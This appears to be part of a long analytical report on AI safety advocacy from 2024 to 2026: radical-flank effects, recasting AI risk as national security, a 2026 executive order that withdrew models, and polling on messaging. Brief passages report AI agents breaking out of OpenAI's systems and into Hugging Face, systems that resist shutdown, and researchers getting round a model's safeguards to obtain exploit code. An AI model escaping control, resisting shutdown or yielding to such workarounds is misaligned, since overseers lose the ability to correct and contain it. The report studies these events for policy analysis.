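A radical group can change how people see a moderate group in the same movement, which researchers call the radical flank effect. The effect is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the public blames them for what the radicals do.

Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more after also reading about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the group seemed less radical by contrast. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. If that carries over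 to AI, StopAI's blockade could have helped PauseAI, while its demand for a permanent ban would have done little.

Some evidence comes from real protests too. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50 to 53 percent. The change was small, and the survey had no comparison group of people who had not lived through the protests. But in six earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them.

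A contrast like this works only if people know about both groups and can tell them apart. Neither condition held well here. Just Stop Oil was famous in Britain, whereas only one outlet came to StopAI's press conference in its home city. The wider public often heard about StopAI only because of Kirchner, and the names StopAI and PauseAI are easy to mix up. The effect on PauseAI was therefore probably close to zero until November 2025.

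The violence then made StopAI's effect on PauseAI negative, at least for a while. Elmore was on her way to a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the firebombing. StopAI was only partly responsible, since the suspect was not a member, but the earlier threat made it easier for journalists to include both groups in one story about violence. Any damage to PauseAI does not seem to have lasted, since its recruitment surged that September.

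Kaufmyn's jailing is the best example of a positive effect. Democracy Now! played a short recording of the retired teacher, then gave most of the segment to Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers. He calmly explained what superintelligence is and why governments should make building it a crime. Her jailing gave the program a reason to cover the subject, which gave ControlAI time to make its case. Leahy's demand was about as drastic as hers, which fits the experimental finding that tactics matter more than demands. But this was a single broadcast, and Leahy might have been invited anyway because AI agents had recently broken out of OpenAI's systems.

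Other people took up direct action in 2026, mostly for other reasons. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes protests in March against OpenAI's work for the Pentagon. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours on 10 August, until police removed 13 of them. Khan lists the students' concerns as jobs, water use, political influence and the power of big technology companies. StopAI may have shown them that occupying an AI company's office gets attention, but they did not adopt its warning about extinction.

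## Advocates recast the risk as national security, March 2024 to 2026

StopAI tried to force its way into the news. Other people who feared a catastrophe wanted the attention of defense and intelligence officials, so from early 2024 they presented AI as a threat to national security and said less about extinction. Officials listened, and in June 2026 the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. But the government's oversight was largely secret, depended on officials' discretion and dealt mostly with hacking. The same language suited people who wanted the United States to build superintelligence first.

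### Why advocates talked about weapons

No agency has a budget for preventing human extinction, so an official who hears that AI may end humanity has nobody to pass the problem to. Governments do have staff, money and legal powers for stopping the spread of weapons, catching spies and keeping technology from rivals. If an advocate can show that AI falls under one of these tasks, the official can act without a new law or any particular belief about superintelligence.

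Gladstone AI, a four-person company run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing the US government on AI in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials at the early briefings agreed that the risks were significant but said that another department was responsible. Late that year the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

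In the United States, national security wording also avoided a partisan quarrel. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that some Republicans regarded "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, since the term sometimes covered misinformation and diversity. Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting safety standards in line with "Biden-era censorship". That accusation would be much harder to make against a plan to keep terrorists from making biological weapons.

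Advocates could describe most of the same risks in either language:

| Risk | As AI safety | As national security |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A system pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists being switched off | A danger comparable to weapons of mass destruction threatens global stability |
| Competition | Companies skip safety tests for fear of falling behind | Countries enter an arms race that could end in war |
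| Theft of a model | Someone copies a dangerous system and removes its safeguards | A foreign government steals an American system and uses it against the United States |
| Spread of AI chips | Governments track chips so that they can stop dangerous training runs | Governments track chips so that smugglers cannot take them to China |

The two versions do not always lead to the same policy. The last row lists the same measure for both, but with different purposes. Someone who wants to track chips because of China may also want American companies to train bigger models as fast as they can.

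### The Gladstone report, March 2024

Gladstone delivered its 247-page report, *Defense in Depth*, in February 2024 and released it on 11 March. In it, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote that advanced AI was creating "WMD-like" risks, meaning risks like those of weapons of mass destruction. They divided these into weaponization, such as AI-designed biological attacks, and loss of control. They mentioned human extinction in the executive summary's argument only in a footnote, which defines catastrophic risks as those up to and including extinction.

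They also borrowed a measure of danger from nuclear policy, where a country's "breakout" time is how long it would need to make enough material for a bomb. For AI, they defined it as the time someone would need to train a system from scratch to match the current best. Officials would decide how much warning they needed and set the rules accordingly. As an example, Harris and colleagues worked out rules under which anyone would need at least 18 months to train a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions.

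Their proposals were much less conventional than their language. They wanted emergency safeguards and export controls within one to three years, then a federal agency to license AI development, criminal and civil liability, and finally a treaty verified by an international agency. Companies would need permission to train models above a certain level of computing power. Congress would ban training above a higher level, which the agency could set just above what was used to train GPT-4. TIME reported that they also wanted the government to urgently consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), possibly with jail time for offenders.

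Officials had paid for a report that recommended something almost as drastic as a pause, though they would probably have ignored a PauseAI protest outside their building. They had not agreed to the recommendation, and the report's first page states that its views are not those of the US government. The State Department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to its list of risks.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock". He was more sympathetic to the worry about open-source models, but asked whether a ban would simply move their developers to Europe.

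The press went back to writing about extinction. TIME put "extinction-level" in its headline, and GZERO Media titled its interview with Jeremie Harris *Avoiding extinction*. Editors evidently still thought in the spring of 2024 that extinction would interest readers. The third author, former Defense Department official Mark Beall, left Gladstone to start a political action committee for AI safety, which he launched the day the report came out.

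### Slowing the race or winning it

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI until it fired him that spring, published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly match human AI researchers by 2027 and then speed up its own development until it reached superintelligence. He shared Gladstone's fear that companies might lose control of such systems, and he thought the companies' security was so poor that they were practically handing their secrets to China. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development before the end of the decade.

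Unlike the Gladstone report, Aschenbrenner's essays called for the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first. He argued that a comfortable lead would let them slow down at the critical moment and spend some months on safety, which a close race would not allow. The essays reached readers well outside the AI safety field, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended them to her followers that September.

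That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further. Kraus reports that it recommended a program like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This was close to the kind of AI that MIRI wanted to ban.

Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and AI safety groups were already exchanging advice on how to adapt. Some of it recommended working on issues where their goals overlapped with Republicans', such as chip smuggling, security at AI companies, and biological and nuclear threats, or at least avoiding proposals that openly went against American security or economic interests. The Defense Department looked like a promising ally because it had a large budget that Republicans were unlikely to cut. Treaties purely about AI safety looked hopeless,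 and the advice listed PauseAI's plan and *A Narrow Path* among those with poor prospects.

This advice was sensible for getting meetings, but following it meant judging proposals partly by how well they suited the incoming government. A group that followed it strictly could not have called for the United States alone to pause, and probably could not have called for any pause that bound American companies.

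In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for AI because China would notice it and might respond with force. They expected countries to deter one another. If one country tried to build superintelligence for itself, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps later by attacking data centers. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to build up American chip manufacturing.

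Critics doubted that spies could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one in time, or that sabotage would stop it for long. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks, because there is no agreed sign that a company has come too close to superintelligence, whereas everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has gone off.

Hendrycks's tone had changed a great deal since his center issued its one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, but he was still trying to stop anyone from racing to superintelligence. Gladstone wanted to slow frontier development, starting with American companies. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead, partly for safety, and the commission wanted Congress to pay for a race. All of them told officials that AI mattered enormously to national security, and an official who remembered only that could reasonably have supported any of their plans.

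### Two institutes drop the word "safety"

In February 2025, just after the Paris AI summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus points out that it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

The Center for AI Policy, which had lobbied Congress for mandatory audits, thought the change from "safety" to "security" might draw attention away from accidents. Its paper *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "safety" covers any kind of harm, including accidents, while "security" usually implies an attacker. The institute's new priorities were biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which all have a human culprit, unlike a malfunction in an AI system running a power grid. The center compared this focus to worrying about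 who is flying an airplane and ignoring whether the airplane works.

Loss of control is this kind of harm, so a strict reading of "security" would have excluded what most AI safety organizations feared most. The British institute read the word more broadly, and that July it announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The clearest losses were therefore bias and misinformation, which groups such as MIRI had never worked on, so civil rights campaigners had more reason to complain than those groups did.

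The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a few months later. Its new tasks included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which has little to do with safety or security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's mandate as reoriented around national security. CAISI continued to test frontier models, so the new name probably helped it survive under a president who had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety.

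Recasting the risk as national security did not make governments generally cautious again. The G7 leaders' statement on AI in June 2025 did not use the word "safety" or mention AI-assisted biological threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against smothering the technology in bureaucracy, but it also addressed some risks. Just Security found that some AI safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations.

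### Do the warnings feed a race?

In January 2025, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argued that advocates were about to cause what they feared. If they persuaded the US government that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies, he predicted, the government would develop AI for the military, as he says it has done with every powerful technology of the past century, rather than regulate it to a halt. It would probably use the same researchers.

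Landau-Taylor's best evidence is what happened when advocates warned entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference and helped found OpenAI months later. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading advocates, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up AI. Both said it might, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. Landau-Taylor admits that he was partly wrong too, because he expected a race between countries and the race was between American companies.

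The history is damaging, but it does not show that governments will behave like investors. An investor who hears that a technology is powerful hopes to profit from it, whereas a government also has to protect people from it. The United States, for example, renounced biological weapons in 1969 after developing them for more than two decades. This supports Landau-Taylor's account of how such programs begin, but not his suggestion that restraint is hopeless.

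Landau-Taylor also assumes that advocates want to buy time for institutions to improve, which he considers foolish because American institutions are getting worse. Many advocates replied that they want the time for alignment research, which builds up whether or not governments improve. Others argued that government money could help safety more than it helped AI companies. By one reader's estimate, the world spent about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. A government could multiply safety spending many times over but would struggle to double spending on capabilities. This argument works only if the government chooses to spend on safety, and Landau-Taylor expects it to spend on weapons.

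Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute agreed that talk of a race was dangerous, but he blamed the people calling for one. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he distinguished an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes. He considered the race to build AI that outperforms humans a suicide race, because nobody knows how to control such a system. The following month he criticized the commission's Manhattan Project proposal on the same grounds and called it a threat to American security.

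Tegmark used the national security argument against the race. If a superintelligent system would escape its builder's control, the United States has a selfish reason not to build one, even if it does not trust China at all. He wanted each country to set safety standards for its own companies and to compete over AI tools that people can control. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that control is unsolved. Aschenbrenner thought it was solvable with enough of a lead, so their main disagreement was over a technical question that more discussion of China could not settle.

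Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the technology industry's power, raised a different objection. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that talk of an arms race and of existential risk has let AI companies avoid the safety standards that other dangerous technologies have to meet. They cite Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the original Manhattan Project, who thought that society should decide how much risk to accept and that engineers should then show whether a machine meets the limit. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and aimed for a far lower number. Under the strictest grade in one modern scale, a safety system may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed.

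AI companies have no such numbers. For instance, they promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without saying how small the chance has to be. They also test general abilities, whereas aviation regulators approve a particular design for a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West fear that armed forces will accept these tests as proof that a model is ready to choose targets or gather intelligence. They point out that Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech that also praised reliable power plants, whose reliability comes from engineers' worry about safety.

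Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism of military use of AI is convincing, but they are less fair to the AI safety organizations, which they group with companies that want faster adoption. Gladstone, MIRI and PauseAI all wanted stricter limits than any then in force. Khlaaf and Myers West were also skeptical of claims about what AI could do. By 2026 that skepticism was out of date for hacking, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

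Policymakers in Washington would have heard plenty about a race with China even if every AI safety organization had kept quiet. Kraus attributes the turn away from safety to Trump's influence, competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing success of AI products. Andreessen Horowitz had already used Chinese competition as an argument against SB 1047 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. One of Trump's influential donors called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Advocates who adopted the language of a race probably made it a little more respectable, and they gave up a chance to challenge it.

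### The government withdraws two models

The "exogenous shock" that Greg Allen had mentioned came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directed officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".

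Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help choose. A leaked draft that Trump had declined to sign reportedly allowed 90 days. The program was voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order does not mention loss of control or biological weapons, and it does not use the word "safety".

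Some people in policy saw this as a beginning. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) thought it established institutions the country would need as AI improved. Landau-Taylor had named IAPS among the groups likely to cause a military race. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, saw the outline of a workable system but regretted that it was not mandatory. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) also thought it was a good start that needed stronger policy behind it.

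Ten days later the voluntary part looked doubtful. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of a new model: Fable 5 for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organizations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

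According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same code, including much weaker models already on sale.

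If that is right, the government withdrew a product over an ability that people could easily get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but CAISI's researchers also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The company trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, although the government had ruled out licensing four weeks earlier.

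On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request and without waiting for a directive. It told the government who the partners were, and officials cleared a broad launch in early July.

### What kind of oversight this was

Critics on both the right and left concluded that the United States now licensed frontier AI in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the program a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval. Adam Conner reached the same conclusion in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He accepted that restricting Anthropic's models might have been legitimate, but he worried that no law defined the power. He warned that a president could secretly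 give his own party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a company whose rival his family had invested in.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced in September that the legal nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for information about it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in *Lawfare* on 13 October, Conner (2026) still could not tell which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. In November *The Information* reported that the administration was still refusing to release the framework.

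Secrecy is partly a result of framing the risk as national security. Scholars use the term "securitization" for when officials treat an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group may handle it outside ordinary politics. RUSI applies the idea to frontier AI and contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets regulators demand access to a model, but under published powers. Some details of a hacking test should stay secret because they could help attackers, but it is harder to see why the public cannot know which companies have agreed to what.

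Two articles offered other explanations for the June directive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system "arbitrary" and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of its models. The Defense Department had already labeled the company a supply chain risk. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the directive as a continuation of Trump's habit of governing by broad discretion. Neither account explains the treatment of GPT-5.6 well, since the government also held back that model despite having no comparable dispute with OpenAI.

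These events also complicate Landau-Taylor's prediction of a military takeover. The government slowed the release of two companies' best models, which suggests it cared about more than winning a race. But it also arranged to see new models before almost anyone else, and it put the NSA in charge of deciding which ones were powerful. Tech Policy Press objected to that choice partly because the NSA hacks foreign computers. By December 2026 military interest had clearly grown, but the takeover had not happened, and private companies were still building the leading American models.

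Advocates of the security frame can fairly say that it helped stop a release, which the other strategies had not done. The Center for AI Policy's model bill and SB 1047 were both meant to block dangerous releases, but neither became law. In June 2026 the federal government stopped a release within three days. Advocates can claim only part of the credit, because Mythos alarmed officials more than any report had, and Anthropic itself spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind the order.

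The result also falls well short of what Gladstone had proposed, which was a licensing agency set up by law, liability for companies and an international treaty. The United States got something like licensing, but without a law behind it, and got neither the liability nor the treaty. Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The existing process is not statutory, so a future president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's.

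The order's narrow scope matters most for catastrophic risk. An export control limits who may use a model, which makes sense if the danger is a foreign hacker, but it does nothing about a system that its own developer cannot control. Early access before release would not have helped with the agents that broke loose in May 2026 either, because that happened inside OpenAI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, has proposed closing this gap by making companies disclose any system that reaches the state of the art, whatever its stage of development. The institute framed the proposal as a national security measure, but many people at MIRI would probably support it.

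## Advocates turn to harms people already know, 2024 to 2026

The national security argument suited officials, but it gave most voters little reason to care. To reach the public, some AI safety organizations talked instead about deepfakes, fraud, job losses and harm to children. People find some of these subjects more compelling than extinction, and someone who worries about one AI harm usually worries about others. Most Americans support strict rules for frontier AI when pollsters ask about them, but nobody has shown that people who join a campaign over jobs or children go on to push for those rules.

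### The campaigns against deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of a person who did not agree to it. ControlAI began campaigning against deepfakes in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Its paper *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024) called for making it a crime to create or spread a deepfake and for allowing victims to sue. Companies that build AI systems or provide access to them would also be liable unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent deepfakes. Developers would have to show that users could not easily get around their safeguards.

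Developer liability was the part of ControlAI's proposal that mattered for catastrophic risk. The principle that a company is liable for what other people do with its model could later cover biological weapons, and SB 1047 used a version of it. The proposal does not make this argument or mention extinction or superintelligence.

In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute launched the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes with the same demand. The institute's *Combatting Deepfakes* lists partners that had rarely worked with AI safety groups, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the children's charity Plan International. According to Cumming's *ARA and Annie Lennox speak out on deepfakes* (2024), the singer Annie Lennox joined in August.

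Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, organized an open letter that same February, and Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Yoshua Bengio had signed it. Brady (2024), in *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats*, also named Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini as signatories. Russell has long warned about losing control of AI, while Buolamwini is best known for exposing bias in facial recognition. Few statements from the previous year had brought together people focused on these two problems.

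The campaigns won support but not the law they wanted. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports draft bills for Britain and the United States and endorsements of its policy from 64 British legislators, but no enacted law. In October, *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024) quoted two House members, one from each party, who wanted developers held liable, although its title suggests a decision by the whole House. Congress later passed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. It punishes people who publish intimate deepfakes without consent and makes websites remove them, but it puts no duty on the companies whose models produce them.

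ControlAI's campaign on deepfakes ended in June 2024, and within months the group was talking to legislators about superintelligence. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported the superintelligence campaign, compared with 64 for the one on deepfakes. This suggests that legislators will listen to warnings about extinction as well as to milder messages. It doesn't prove that extinction is the better subject, because the later campaign ran for longer and may have benefited from contacts made during the earlier one.

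### The argument of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*

The public may be different from legislators. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that direct talk of existential risk does not build a mass movement and probably cannot. Two of them worked for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, and the others for a campaign agency and a think tank. Their starting point was that most people favor regulating AI but rank it well below problems such as war and unemployment, and that lobbyists have more say over the law when voters are not paying attention.

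They took their explanation from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, so a message like "everyone dies" may catch their attention and then make them defensive. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid progress feel unreal, and they engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

Google searches seemed to support the turn to familiar harms. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023 but stayed very low throughout. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI. In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

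Trippenbach and colleagues then tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can call everything important. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk also ranked last or second to last in most age and political groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

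They recommended recruiting people through concerns about jobs and children, then using the public pressure to push for rules that also cover catastrophic risk. Anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to mandatory testing before release, outside audits and liability for developers. They compared this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They did not expect the broader rules to follow automatically, and warned that a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots.

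The evidence is good enough to show that extinction is a poor opening line for a stranger with no interest in AI. It is much weaker on whether extinction can build a movement:

- The test ranks messages against each other. A message can finish last and still persuade people, and there was no comparison group who read nothing.
- Nobody in the test had to do anything.
- Three sentences are a small sample of everything one could say about a theme. A single odd message about an AI therapist dragged down the whole mental health score.
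- The researchers borrowed the psychology from other subjects and concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI.

Their own focus groups also showed a weakness in the winning theme. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

The 1983 film *The Day After* is hard to explain with the theory, because it showed mass death in a nuclear war and still moved public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that is right, a warning of mass death can work once people have seen something real that resembles it.

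Other communicators used the findings. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 proposal for a neutral body to test messages about AI, relied on them. But its author cautioned that movements typically shift opinion by between a few percentage points and the low double digits, and have weaker effects on policy.

### What randomized experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested an old complaint against the AI safety groups, that stories about extinction distract people from present harms. If so, people who have just read such stories should rate present harms as less serious. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's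 existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing.

The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

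These results also count against the claim that people instinctively reject talk of extinction, since reading five headlines made them take it somewhat more seriously. But the experiments measured only what people thought just after reading. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they cannot show whether newspapers, funders or regulators neglect present harms.

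The reverse question, whether worry about present harms reduces worry about extinction, matters more for the strategy of leading with everyday harms. When Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, welcomed the study in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reader noted that it had not tested this.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested the jobs theme in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read either no statement or a made-up politician's statement about automation and AI that was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and offered participants a choice of real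 petitions.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | no clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from the group that read nothing, 64 percent of whom wanted intervention. Warning people about jobs changed what they wanted from government but did not make them more willing to sign anything. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the effect on policy views had disappeared.

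About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, and about 3 percent did. That gap is a good reason to be cautious about the Seismic ranking, which is based entirely on what people said would make them act. But Battiston and colleagues had no group read about extinction, so messages about jobs might still work better than messages about extinction. Reading a single statement in a survey also influences people much less than months of news.

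More detail does not seem to help either. In an October 2025 survey for the website Clearer Thinking, half the participants read one sentence about each of 16 AI concerns, and the other half also read a longer description with examples. Travis M. found in *Study Report* that the longer version raised average concern by only 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

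A real incident may persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe better than warnings from AI company leaders do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, where people turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. The script began with jobs, children and privacy, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with regulation. In July, the catastrophe section used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives. In August, it used the story of the AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

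This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. The consultancy does not say how many people took part, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. Still, the result fits the nuclear example.

### From a worry about jobs to limits on frontier AI

The Clearer Thinking survey, in which 403 Americans rated their concern about each of the 16 issues, is the best guide to how these worries compare. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, jobs fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, though many adjacent issues scored too close together to rank reliably. Even superintelligence scored above "somewhat concerned" on average. Relationships with AI came fifteenth, which is surprising given Seismic's 60 percent. This is probably because Clearer Thinking asked about bonds with AI companions,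 while Seismic asked about AI's effect on human relationships. Clearer Thinking did not ask about harm to children.

People who were more concerned about one harm tended to be more concerned about every other. The average correlation between two concerns was 0.48, which means that someone well above average on one would typically be about half as far above average on the other. A single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) similarly found that separate concerns were tightly connected among people who saw AI as a risk.

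So a campaign about jobs will probably recruit people who are already more worried than average about superintelligence. But the correlation doesn't show that making someone worry more about jobs will make them worry more about superintelligence. Some of it may also come from people who give high answers to every question.

But people may not need to worry about catastrophe to support rules meant to prevent it. In the first round of its focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported all six policies it tested, whether or not they feared catastrophe. The policies in its recommended script include government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" and stronger controls on chip exports.

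The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. In it, 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which is close to MIRI's interim demand. But when voters had to choose between mandatory standards and a ban on more powerful AI, 66 percent chose standards and 21 percent chose the ban. The institute campaigns for such standards, so it had an interest in the result.

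The same poll shows that local opposition to data centers can easily be reduced. Fifty-seven percent of respondents wanted to ban a data center in their area if it came with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did if it came with mandatory safeguards. The AI Policy Institute chose to include protection against extreme risks in those safeguards, but a company negotiating with a town would more likely offer cheaper electricity.

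Organizations are the most encouraging case. After taking part in the deepfake campaign, SAG-AFTRA and NOW supported SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes. They might have done so anyway, since the bill's sponsors were seeking Hollywood's support. But organizations, unlike most individual recruits, have staff who can follow a subject from one bill to the next.

A person who joins out of concern for jobs or children will therefore probably accept limits on frontier AI if a campaign puts them in the same bill, but is unlikely to demand them and may well stop campaigning once a law addresses the original harm. The content of the bill matters a great deal because a company can prove that its chatbot does not encourage self-harm without anyone checking whether the underlying model could help build a weapon. To settle the question, somebody would have to recruit people with randomly assigned messages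 and check a year later who was still active and what they were asking for, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Objections from both sides

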